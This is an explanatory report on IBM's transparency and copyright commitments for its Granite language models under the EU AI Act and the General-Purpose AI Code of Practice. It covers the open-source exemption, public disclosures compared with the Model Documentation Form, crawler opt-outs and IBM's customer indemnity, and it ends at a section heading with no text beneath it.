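# IBM's transparency commitments for Granite under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

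## What IBM signed and what it requires for Granite

Granite is IBM's family of language models for businesses, most of them small by current standards. Anyone can download their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. IBM also sells access to Granite through its watsonx.ai platform. *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, notes that the Granite 4.0 models carry the Apache licence and target work such as following instructions, calling other software and answering from retrieved documents. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reports that IBM advertises these models as needing less memory than conventional ones, especially on long queries. IBM promotes Granite for high-stakes uses in finance,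 healthcare and the public sector.

Customers in those fields have their own legal duties, and they need facts about the underlying model to meet them. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires the model's developer to supply those facts. Its rules cover any general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is the provider, which for Granite is IBM. A company that builds Granite into its own AI system is a downstream provider. It normally remains one even if it fine-tunes Granite, because the Commission treats a customer as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

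### The four duties of Article 53

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text in force, which sets four duties for providers:

- Technical documentation, under Article 53(1)(a). The provider keeps an up-to-date record of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results. It hands this over on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, and to national authorities.
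- Information for downstream providers, under Article 53(1)(b). This has to be good enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves.
- A copyright policy, under Article 53(1)(c). The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the opt-outs by which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining.
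- A training-content summary, under Article 53(1)(d). The provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content on a template from the AI Office.

Only the training-content summary has to be public. A provider could fully meet the technical documentation requirement without anyone outside the AI Office seeing the documents.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes its three chapters. The Transparency chapter covers the documentation for authorities and downstream providers, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies subject to Article 55, whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

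### IBM's signature

MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) lists IBM among the initial signatories that the Commission named on 1 August 2025, the day before the Article 53 duties began to apply. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) puts the number of initial signatories at 26. Neither report gives the exact day IBM signed.

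The European Commission's list of signatories does not show which chapters each company signed, except for a note that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. IBM has no such note, which suggests that it signed at least the Transparency and Copyright chapters. It is less clear whether IBM also signed the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, companies without systemic-risk models can adopt that chapter voluntarily if they specify which of their models it will cover.

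Before signing the Code, IBM had joined the EU AI Pact in September 2024, a set of voluntary promises to prepare for the AI Act before its rules took effect. The Pact's core pledges covered companies' internal governance, identifying systems likely to be high-risk, and staff training, but not the documentation of individual models.

Searches found no IBM statement on why it signed the Code. The closest is its policy agenda for Europe, in which IBM (2024) asked that companies like itself be "closely associated" with the drafting of codes and guidelines under the Act. A few months later, IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) argued for open models on the grounds that wider scrutiny helps people find and fix vulnerabilities, and it cited Stanford University's recognition of Granite as one of the most transparent language models. Both documents predate the final Code and are consistent with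 signing it, but neither explains the decision.

### What signing does in law

Signing gives IBM a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard written to support the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this Code is adequate for that purpose. In its July 2025 guidelines on the scope of the rules, the European Commission (2025) committed to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It can also expect more requests for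 information.

Even if IBM adheres to the Code, that is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Code's objectives, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Following a harmonised standard would give IBM a legal presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not. IBM can withdraw from the Code at any time, but its Article 53 duties would remain.

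### The Transparency chapter, measure by measure

The chapter contains one commitment, on documentation, which it divides into three measures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts an unofficial copy of the full text, titled *Transparency Chapter*, on its AI Act website.

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to have documented everything listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time it places a model on the EU market. Filling in the Form is optional, so IBM could keep the same information in another format. IBM must update the documentation when the facts change, including for new versions of the same model, and keep superseded versions of the documentation until ten years after the model reached the market.

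Under Measure 1.2, the signatory publishes contact details, normally on its website, through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request documentation. The signatory answers the AI Office's requests by the deadline given in each one. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and can ask only for items strictly necessary for its own task or a national authority's. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office.

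The signatory should make the downstream providers' part of the documentation available to them without waiting for a request. Downstream providers can ask for more information if they need it to integrate the model or comply with the Act. The signatory has a reasonable time to reply, up to 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. Trade secrets and other confidential business information remain protected.

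Under the chapter, signatories "are encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose some or all of the documentation to the public. A signatory can follow this provision by considering disclosure and publishing nothing. The contact details are therefore the only item in the chapter that an outsider can reliably check.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories commit to checking their documentation for accuracy and integrity, keeping it as evidence of compliance and protecting it from unintended changes. The measure encourages them to follow established technical standards but does not provide for an outside audit.

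The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies whether each field is for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers or some combination of them. In several places, it also requires more precise answers for some recipients than for others.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release dates, architecture, intended uses, acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
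| Types and sources of training data; how the provider processed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Steps of the training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data; checks for unlawful content and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
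| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Days | Range | No |
| Energy used in training; compute used in running the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware, software and technical means needed for integration | No | No | Yes |

A bank that builds on Granite would learn which broad categories of data went into the model, because the Form has tick boxes for web crawling, public datasets, private third-party datasets, user data and synthetic data. It would not learn from the Form how much data or computation IBM used. Even the AI Office gets fairly short answers, with a recommended length of 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. A provider may also enter "N/A" for energy if its compute or hardware supplier has withheld the critical information.

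### Whether the open-source exemption covers Granite

Much of this may not apply to Granite. Article 53(2) exempts some open-source models from the duties to document the model for authorities and to inform downstream providers. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and its weights and information on its architecture and use must be public. The Transparency chapter likewise exempts such models from its three measures. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, but the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and no Granite model is known to have that status.

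A table in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, shows that the open-source exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training-content summary. In its guidelines, the Commission reasons that an open licence reveals little about a model's training data or how its developer dealt with copyright.

Apache 2.0 easily passes the licence test. It has none of the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms, which are research-only use, bans on redistribution, extra licensing above a certain number of users and separate commercial licences for particular uses. The difficulty is that IBM also charges for Granite on watsonx.ai.

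The case against exemption starts with the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital denies the open-source exceptions to components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised". It treats providing technical support or other services related to the component, "including through a software platform", as monetisation, which is close to a description of watsonx.ai. The recital adds that posting a model on an open repository is not in itself monetisation, but this can be read narrowly to mean that free posting does not count against IBM but does not offset the paid channel either. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) also lists hosted access for a fee as a sign of monetisation, without qualification.

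The case for exempting Granite rests on the wording of the European Commission's guidelines, which is narrower than the Future of Life Institute's overview of them. The guidelines' example of a model that does not qualify is one "exclusively hosted by the provider" on a platform that charges for access. The overview omits the word "exclusively", which puts Granite outside the example because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere without paying IBM. The guidelines also allow paid services alongside a free model, including premium versions and additional tools, as long as nobody has to buy them and free access continues. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) likewise treats purely optional paid services as compatible with the exemption.

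The downloadable models seem to qualify for the exemption. The monetisation test appears in the recital, not in Article 53(2), and recitals help courts to interpret EU law but do not create obligations by themselves. The Commission has also committed to basing enforcement on the guidelines. However, its *General FAQ* on the guidelines acknowledges that they are not binding, that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court that applied the recital literally could decide that the models are not exempt. Any Granite model that IBM offered only through watsonx.ai would match the Commission's example of monetisation and lose the exemption, even if the downloadable models kept it.

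The guidelines also treat requiring users to hand over personal data for access much like charging a price, unless the data is processed strictly for the model's security. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM says it is a business-to-business company that does not collect watsonx prompts to train Granite. This addresses the most obvious concern but does not rule out every other use of customer data.

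The other condition for the exemption is that the provider publish at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. Downstream providers would otherwise receive much of this information under the Code. No Code measure requires IBM to publish its documents on Granite, but if IBM wants the exemption, it is legally required to make some of their content public.

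If Granite is exempt, IBM's signature does not require it to complete the Form or keep other documentation for the open releases. Otherwise, IBM must hold the full documentation and supply it as Measure 1.2 describes. The lack of a published Form would not show whether Granite is exempt, since IBM could lawfully keep a completed one confidential.

### Whether the Code covers the training-content summary

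IBM must publish the training-content summary under either reading of the exemption. There is some disagreement about whether signatories also committed to this by signing the Code. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the advocacy group Open Future criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing models without proper summaries, arguing that by signing the Code these companies had "explicitly acknowledged and committed themselves" to the summary obligation. They did not mention IBM, but their argument would apply to any company that signed the same text.

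The Transparency chapter supports only the "acknowledged" half of that claim. Its commitment covers only Article 53(1)(a) and (b). Measure 1.2 says that some of the documented information may also be needed for the summary that providers must publish under Article 53(1)(d). The Form also refers to the summary, mainly to use the definitions in the summary's template. Neither passage contains a promise to publish the summary. The European Commission presents the Copyright chapter as a way to meet the copyright-policy duty and assigns the summary to a separate template with its own guidelines.

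The specific commitment is narrower than the statements of purpose that Open Future could cite in reply. The Code's stated objectives include ensuring that providers comply with their obligations under the Act, and the Commission describes the Transparency and Copyright chapters together as a route to compliance with Article 53.

If IBM failed to publish a summary for a Granite model that requires one, it would breach the Act itself, and withdrawing from the Code would not cure the breach. The European Commission said it would initially presume good faith from signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment. That assurance applies to commitments under the Code, which do not include publishing the summary, so it gives IBM little protection if one is missing.

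## What IBM has published about how Granite is built

IBM may lawfully keep its Model Documentation Form private, so most customers and researchers depend on what it chooses to publish. It has published a lot, and the fullest account covers Granite 3, which IBM released before signing the Code in 2025. For Granite 4.1 and 4.2, its newest language models, IBM explains the training recipe in more detail but names fewer datasets and gives no totals for compute or energy.

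### Documents from before the signature

IBM described its first Granite models in a white paper that includes a list of datasets. Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, a May 2024 assessment of those models, quotes IBM's reasons for assembling its own training data instead of using public compilations such as The Pile or C4. IBM wrote that these compilations had too little material from some fields that matter to businesses, and that critics had objected to toxic, harmful and pirated content in them.

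The Granite 3.0 technical paper is more useful for tracing the data. Its appendix names training datasets over nine pages and links to the publicly available ones. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it curated the unlinked datasets itself and has not made them public. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the whole training set.

IBM wrote its Responsible Use Guide for companies that build on Granite. The guide covers recommended and discouraged uses, tools for reducing risk, energy calculations and the style of response that IBM aims for. It also covers Granite Guardian, a separate model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. Much of this is the kind of information that downstream providers need under Article 53. People who download the weights do not have to follow the guide, because the Apache licence does not restrict how they use them.

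Customers of watsonx.ai do face restrictions, including one that affects the "intended uses" field of the Form. According to terms that IBM quoted to Stanford CRFM, the service is "not intended for use in a high-risk context" as the AI Act defines it, and customers who want such a use should contact IBM's privacy office. IBM also promotes Granite for high-stakes work in finance and healthcare. This can be consistent with the terms, because the Act's high-risk category covers specific uses such as credit scoring, and a bank has many other uses. But a customer who read only the promotional pages could easily miss the restriction.

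### Stanford's transparency index

The most detailed figures on Granite come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in December 2025. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators on how a company builds, tests and distributes its models. The researchers award a point for each indicator that the company's answer satisfies.

IBM scored 95 on the index. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes this as the highest score in the index's history, 23 percentage points above the next-best model. Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM Granite 4.0 Achieves 2x Faster AI Inference Speeds* adds that IBM improved more than any other developer since the previous edition, while the industry average fell.

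Many of IBM's answers to Stanford CRFM concern Granite 3.0 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. IBM said it trained this model on 12 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) using 5.66×10^23 FLOP. It calculated the compute by multiplying 832,102 Nvidia H100 chip-hours by a measured rate of 6.8×10^17 FLOP per chip-hour. To calculate energy use, IBM multiplied the same hours by 700 watts per chip and added 30% for data-centre overheads, which gives 757 MWh. It put the total cost at about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run.

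IBM also estimated the compute for developing the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, at 5.30×10^24 FLOP, about nine times the compute for the final run of the 8B model. Few outsiders could work out the total from the finished models, because it depends on how many trial runs IBM made.

Customers who fine-tune Granite 3.0 8B can use the published compute figure to work out when they would become the provider of a new model. The threshold is one-third of that figure, or about 1.9×10^23 FLOP. The figure is also less than 6% of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

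IBM missed five indicators:

- Train-test overlap, or how much of the benchmark material also appears in the training data. A large overlap can make benchmark scores overstate a model's ability. IBM had not measured it for Granite 3.
- Reproducible tests of safety mitigations. IBM had no before-and-after comparison for others to repeat. It argued that a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, is unsuitable for the same tests.
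- Usage by country. IBM said that most watsonx.ai usage of Granite was in the US, but gave no country figures.
- The largest enterprise users. IBM said it had no access to usage data, but the researchers pointed out that it could have ranked customers by revenue.
- Statistics on how often IBM enforces its acceptable use policy, which it does not publish.

### What the score leaves open

IBM earned some of the 95 points by explaining why it had nothing to disclose. Stanford CRFM awarded five points because IBM said it lacked data on usage channels, the amount of usage, the types of query, external products that use Granite, and users of IBM's own products. IBM earned others by confirming that it does not do something, such as detect text that Granite has generated or coordinate evaluations with governments after release. The index's criteria allow this, and a clear "no" can help a customer,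 but it makes the score a poor measure of how much is known about Granite.

The researchers also do not seem to check IBM's figures against each other. IBM earned the point for training time by reporting 120 days and 832,102 chip-hours. Elsewhere it reported using 768 chips, which would reach that total in only about 45 days of continuous running. Interruptions or a changing number of chips could account for the difference, but IBM does not explain it in its answers.

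The biggest problem with using the score to assess IBM's record under the Code is that IBM probably wrote its answers before it signed, even though Stanford published the result four months after the signing. In those answers, IBM expected to release Granite 4.0 "this summer" and listed the EU AI Pact, but not the Code, among its voluntary commitments. The score is good evidence that IBM was unusually open before the Code took effect, but it provides little evidence of what changed after IBM signed.

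IBM's answers about Granite 4 also differ from later figures for the released models. IBM told Stanford CRFM that Granite 4 Small had 30 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active at a time, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The Decoder reports 22 trillion tokens for all the released Granite 4.0 models. *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, IBM's technical post on the next generation, gives the earlier model's size as 32 billion parameters, with 9 billion active.

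IBM had promised a technical report on Granite 4 for the summer of 2025, with figures on train-test overlap. It is unclear whether IBM published it. The technical post on Granite 4.1 has no overlap figures. In *Data Story*, a review of the Granite 4.2 documents, the data-labelling company Kili Technology found no description of how IBM removes benchmark material from its training data. So IBM does not appear to have filled this gap in the documentation for its newest models, which makes their benchmark scores harder to interpret.

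### Documents since the signature

IBM released Granite 4.0 after the Article 53 duties began. The Decoder reports that the model's training data includes DataComp-LM, GneissWeb, parts of TxT360 and Wikipedia, along with unnamed "business-focused sources". GneissWeb is IBM's filtered collection of web text. IBM Research reports that the company donated the GneissWeb recipe to the Linux Foundation, which gives outsiders a way to reconstruct at least that part of the data.

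IBM later released information about the Granite 4.0 models and datasets as JSON files, which software can read directly. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* presents these files as a first step towards an AI "bill of materials", a standard record of everything that goes into a model. A full version would cover models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Developers usually put such facts in free-text model cards, which vary in format. With structured files, a bank could compare models automatically and check whether they meet its internal policies.

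IBM published the announcement at least four months after signing the Code, since it mentions the December 2025 index result. IBM suggests that the files could help businesses in Europe, where AI rules now apply, by giving companies and regulators an audit trail. In the announcement, IBM does not mention the Code or say that the files follow the Form. It acknowledges that Granite does not yet have a full bill of materials.

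#### Granite 4.1

IBM released Granite 4.1 on 29 April 2026. The model card, IBM's *Granite-4.1-30B-Base*, gives the architecture, supported languages, intended uses and known limitations. It also breaks down the roughly 15 trillion training tokens into five phases, the last of which used 396 billion tokens to increase how much text the model can handle at once.

The technical post on Granite 4.1 gives the mix of data in the main training phases. IBM says that about 59% of the first 10 trillion tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and about 20% were code. In the second phase, the share of mathematics rose from 7% to 35%, and the share of code rose to 30%. These figures are in some ways more informative than IBM's answers on Granite 3 because they describe the mixture used for training, rather than the documents IBM had collected before it settled on a mixture.

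But most of the Granite 4.1 categories are broad labels such as "Math" and "Technical", so a rights holder could not use them to find out whether IBM had trained on a specific dataset. The Granite 3.0 appendix is much better for that purpose.

The post and the model card also omit total compute, training time and energy use. Outsiders can estimate the compute with a common rule of thumb: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For Granite 3.0 8B, this gives 5.76×10^23 FLOP, within 2% of IBM's figure. For the 30-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1, it gives about 2.7×10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A customer could use such an estimate to judge whether its fine-tuning approaches a third of the original compute. Energy use can't be estimated as simply because it depends on how efficiently the chips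 ran.

IBM told Stanford CRFM that it would delay any model that scored below 0.8 on AttaQ, its safety test made up of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. IBM reports scores of 81.88, 81.19 and 85.76 out of 100 for the three sizes of Granite 4.1. All three are above the equivalent threshold of 80, though the two smaller models pass only narrowly. The test and the scores are both IBM's own, but readers can compare the scores with a standard the company set earlier.

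#### Granite 4.2

IBM released Granite 4.2 on 25 August 2026, and it was still the newest collection of Granite language models on 1 December, as IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* shows. IBM built it by further training the Granite 4.1 base models, so most of what the company has published about their initial training also applies to Granite 4.2.

Kili Technology found IBM's account of the later training stages fairly detailed. IBM fine-tuned the models on about 7.2 million examples, 31.6% of them from AI agents working through tasks, and published a breakdown by subject. It also listed the stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, but did not publish how much data each stage used.

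IBM also released one large part of the training data, the synthetic code, under Apache 2.0. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* puts the synthetic code used in training at 1 trillion tokens, produced with an IBM system called CodeAlchemy. However, Kili Technology found four different figures for the dataset's size in four IBM documents. One gives more than 500 billion synthetic tokens plus 350 billion reasoning tokens, while the dataset's own page estimates about 977 billion in total. The figures may cover different things, but a reader cannot tell which one applies to Granite 4.2.

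The list of other datasets is a bigger gap. The model card, IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B*, refers readers to GitHub for "a full listing of training datasets". When Kili Technology checked on 9 September, two weeks after the release, IBM's disclosures folder there held only a notice that the files were "currently being prepared". IBM may have added them since, but at that point the claim of "full transparency disclosures" in its *Granite 4.2* documentation was not accurate for the training data.

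Kili's review is a vendor's summary and is not always right. For example, it lists the token count for the fifth training phase as unpublished, although IBM gives it in the Granite 4.1 model card.

### What the ISO certificate covers

IBM also cites its certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate covers the management system for Granite language models, meaning the policies, practices and safeguards that IBM uses to develop and deploy them. According to IBM, the audit firm Schellman completed the process in under three months and found no failures to meet the standard. In its announcement, IBM cites an earlier top-five place in Stanford's index, so the announcement came before the December 2025 result.

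An outside firm, Schellman, examined IBM's processes for the certificate, a step the Code does not require. IBM told Stanford CRFM that Schellman had direct access to the training data during the audit. But certifying a management system does not confirm that a particular dataset list is complete or that an energy figure is correct. It also does not oblige IBM to publish either one, so a company with good internal processes could earn the certificate and still disclose very little.

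### How the public information compares with the Form

The table compares Granite 3, the last full generation before IBM signed the Code, with Granite 4.1 and 4.2. "Public" means that IBM has disclosed the substance somewhere, not that it has filled in the Form.

| Main fields of the Form | Granite 3 | Granite 4.1 and 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, release dates and intended uses | Public | Public |
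| Number of parameters | Public | Public |
| Types and sources of training data | Public | Partly public |
| How IBM processed the data | Public | Partly public |
| How IBM obtained and selected data; checks for unlawful content and bias | Partly public | Partly public |
| Amount of data | Public | Public |
| Steps of the training process | Public | Public |
| Training compute | Public | Not found |
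| Training time | Public | Not found |
| Energy used in training | Public | Not found |
| Compute used in running the model | Public | Not found |
| Hardware and software needed for integration | Public | Public |

In its answers to Stanford, IBM made public the training compute, training time and energy for Granite 3, which the Form reserves for authorities. The same figures are missing for the newer models. IBM may well have them in its internal records, but customers no longer get information that it shared about an earlier generation.

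The newer documents better cover the information that IBM must publish to qualify for the open-source exemption. Together, the model cards and the Granite 4.2 documentation describe the models' inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and explain how to run them. That appears to meet the publication condition, even though the dataset list is missing.

The Granite 4.2 documentation, IBM's technical posts and its main trust page, *Granite trust, safety and security*, contain no completed Form and no reference to the Code. The closest link to EU law is in the GitHub notice, where, according to Kili Technology, IBM described the forthcoming files as supporting AI Act reporting.

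Those pages also do not name a contact for documentation requests. IBM has other public channels, including GitHub and Hugging Face for feedback and HackerOne for security reports, but it does not present them as ways to request documentation. If the open-source exemption does not cover Granite, a general feedback channel would probably not satisfy Measure 1.2.

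## Copyright policy and customer indemnity

Even if the open-source exemption covers Granite, Article 53(1)(c) requires IBM to have a copyright policy for it that covers opt-outs. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining without permission if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out by expressly reserving the work. A news site can make that reservation in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit.

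The Code's Copyright chapter turns this duty into more specific commitments. Under its recitals, following the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law. Courts still decide whether a company has complied, so IBM could keep every commitment and still lose an infringement case.

| Commitment in the Copyright chapter | Must IBM make it public? | What IBM has published for Granite |
|---|---|---|
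| A copyright policy in a single document, with staff responsible for it | No, though the Code encourages a public summary | Not found |
| No bypassing of paywalls or similar barriers when crawling | No | Not found |
| No crawling of sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers | No | Mentions its own blocklist, but not the contents |
| Crawlers that follow robots.txt and other established opt-out signals | Yes | Mentions robots.txt only |
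| Information for rights holders about crawlers, with automatic notice of changes | Yes | A crawler name; no notices found |
| Technical safeguards against output that unlawfully copies training content | No | Not found |
| A ban on infringing uses or, for open-source models, a warning in the documentation | Yes | A general ban in its cloud terms; no warning found for the open weights |
| A contact and complaints procedure for rights holders | Yes | Not found |

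IBM may lawfully keep its copyright policy internal, so the fact that it hasn't published one proves little. The missing contact for copyright complaints is more of a concern because signatories commit to providing "easily accessible information" about it. IBM told Stanford CRFM that people can ask it to correct or delete their personal information, and it takes security reports through HackerOne, but neither channel is meant for a publisher who thinks IBM ignored an opt-out.

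### How IBM collects and filters data

IBM told Stanford CRFM that its web crawler checks robots.txt for every URL and "often" uses the name IBMCrawlerBot. A site owner who blocks only that name therefore cannot tell whether IBM also crawls under other names.

Site owners also have to find the crawler's name, which IBM gave in a questionnaire for researchers. Cohere, another signatory, has a web page with the exact lines to add to robots.txt, even though the page lists no crawler in current use. Searches found no similar page from IBM.

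Signatories also commit to following other machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata attached to a file, once standards bodies or rights holders have widely adopted them. IBM's answers mention only robots.txt. IBM proposed a similar file as the starting point for a new opt-out standard in a position paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the robots.txt standard. The company acknowledged that publishers worry about unfair compensation and suggested that sites could point crawlers to a royalty service. The Code encourages such work on standards, but the proposal does not show which signals IBM's own crawler follows.

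IBM removes data from URLs on a blocklist of sites known to share pirated or harmful content. It described this as a step in processing data it had already acquired, whereas the Code requires signatories not to crawl certain sites. IBM's crawler may also skip those sites, and its blocklist may include all of them, but outsiders can't check either.

IBM checks each code repository's licence against a predefined list and removes code without a permissive licence. This is stricter than EU law's opt-out rule, because IBM excludes code unless its owner has allowed reuse. IBM does not describe an equivalent test for web pages.

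IBM also named four organisations that license data to it: OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, IEEE and Scale. It pays licence fees to OntoChem, IEEE and Scale, but its contract with Webhose bars it from discussing payment. Webhose sells data gathered from the web, so the original authors may not have agreed to its use.

Most of these answers concern Granite 3. In newer documentation that includes Granite 4.0, IBM still says that it removes blocklisted URLs and that the data meets its "data clearance and governance standards", but it does not explain there what those standards require.

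### Datasets that other organisations collected

Other organisations collected much of the web text in Granite's training data, so IBM's crawler accounts for only part of it. When Stanford CRFM asked for the five largest public sources, IBM listed FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, both compiled by other organisations, ahead of its own crawled datasets.

The Code's crawling commitments apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. They do not cover a dataset that someone else crawled independently and IBM later downloaded. But the Code's copyright chapter expressly leaves copyright law in force for such data, including the rules on opt-outs, and Article 53(1)(c) makes no exception for it, so IBM's policy should address opt-outs in datasets crawled by others. The filters IBM has described would remove pirated or low-quality pages, but not a lawful, well-written page whose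 owner had opted out.

Common Crawl supplied most of the early training data for Granite 4.1. Its crawler, CCBot, respects robots.txt, but if a publisher blocks only IBMCrawlerBot, CCBot can still collect the site's pages, and they can then be used to train Granite. Blocking CCBot prevents this for future crawls, but Common Crawl warns that it can also make a site harder to find, because some people use the archive for search indexing. The block does not affect copies that dataset builders have already downloaded.

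News publishers have some reason to care about IBM's copyright policy, because IBM estimated that news and politics made up about 10% of the documents it had acquired for training. IBM made this estimate before it decided how much of each dataset to use.

### Safeguards on what Granite produces

A model trained on lawfully obtained text can still infringe copyright by reproducing it. IBM gave Stanford CRFM a list of seven risks it considers when developing Granite, including explicit content, violence and leaks of personal information. The list does not include copying training text. IBM's AttaQ safety threshold averages scores for the same seven risks, so a model could pass it and still reproduce a copyrighted article.

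IBM removes duplicate documents from the training data, citing data quality. This probably also reduces memorisation, since models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. IBM's *Foundation model terms of use in watsonx.ai* (2024) recommends that customers use guardrails and monitor outputs.

IBM's *Terms of use* for its models prohibits unlawful uses but does not mention copyright. IBM's general cloud terms go a little further by banning activity that "violates the rights of others". People who download the weights under Apache 2.0 need not accept either set of terms, which is why the Code requires a warning in the documentation of open-source models.

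### What the indemnity covers

IBM has made firmer public promises on copyright to its customers than to rights holders. When it released the first Granite models for general use in September 2023, IBM (2023) announced that its standard intellectual property indemnity would apply to the models it develops for watsonx. Under this indemnity, IBM covers the cost if a third party brings an infringement claim against a customer.

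IBM says in *Foundation models in watsonx.ai* that it does not cap its liability under this indemnity. It also says that it does not require customers to indemnify IBM for using its models, as some other providers do. However, TermScout, which rates contracts, finds that IBM's Cloud Services Agreement requires customers to indemnify IBM for claims over their own content and for violations of law.

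The detailed indemnity terms are in IBM's Client Relationship Agreement. The version for UK public bodies, *Client Relationship Agreement for G-Cloud 15* (2025), covers claims that an IBM product infringes a patent or copyright. It does not mention trademarks or trade secrets. IBM defends the customer and pays what a court finally awards or IBM agrees to in a settlement. In return, the customer must promptly notify IBM of the claim in writing, supply the information it requests, and let it control the defence and settlement.

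IBM accepts no responsibility for claims based on:

- Other companies' products, or items that IBM did not provide.
- Violations caused by the customer's own content, materials or specifications. This would probably include documents that a customer used to fine-tune Granite.
- An outdated version of the product, if the current version would have avoided the claim.

The exclusion for outdated versions could matter a lot for language models. If IBM retrained Granite without a disputed work, a customer still using the old version might lose its indemnity.

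The agreement exempts infringement payments from its general liability cap, which supports IBM's description of the indemnity as uncapped. But IBM does not cover lost profits or business, so a customer who had to withdraw a product would bear those losses. Documents for a specific purchase also override the general agreement, so a watsonx.ai customer also needs to read the service description.

It is less clear whether the indemnity covers text that Granite generates. IBM treats its models as part of the watsonx.ai service, so the agreement's wording fits fairly well with a claim that IBM infringed copyright by training Granite, but less well with a claim about text that Granite wrote for a customer. IBM's *Models* page extends the indemnity to output from IBM-developed models available on watsonx.ai, but IBM wrote the page for its document-conversion product and hosts it on a test site.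 A customer who relies on this protection should get it in its own contract.

The indemnity also depends on where a customer gets the model. IBM's *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai* excludes IBM models obtained from third-party repositories such as Hugging Face. Customers do not have to use IBM's cloud to be covered. Under IBM's *Supported foundation models*, apparently written for customers who run watsonx.ai on their own servers, the indemnity covers all IBM models in the product. IBM's undated model library lists Granite 4.1 but not 4.2, so customers who want the newest models should check whether they can get them with the indemnity.

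### Two companies using the same weights

Suppose two software companies build the same customer-service assistant on Granite 4.0 Small, one using the model through watsonx.ai and the other using identical weights downloaded from Hugging Face. A publisher then sues both, alleging that IBM trained Granite on the publisher's articles despite an opt-out and that the weights contain copies of them.

The watsonx.ai customer notifies IBM, which takes over the defence and pays any damages. This protection can be cheap. IBM lists the model at $0.0636 per million input tokens and $0.265 per million output tokens, so a company that processes a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month would pay about $117 a month, or $1,400 a year. The terms in the UK agreement would cap IBM's liability for most other claims at 125% of a year's charges, or about $1,750. For the publisher's claim, IBM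 would pay the full award, even if it came to millions.

A company that downloads Granite from Hugging Face has to pay for its own lawyers and any damages if it is sued for infringement. The Apache 2.0 licence provides the weights as is, with no promise that they do not infringe someone's rights. However, the company controls its own defence and can settle without IBM's approval.

The two companies can get much the same information. Both can read IBM's public dataset lists and model cards. Both are also entitled to the documentation for downstream providers, whether or not they pay IBM, unless Granite qualifies for the open-source exemption. Even the full documentation describes only broad types of data, so it would not show whether the publisher's articles were included. The watsonx.ai customer could try to negotiate for more, but IBM's published terms do not promise it.

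### Whether the indemnity can replace disclosure

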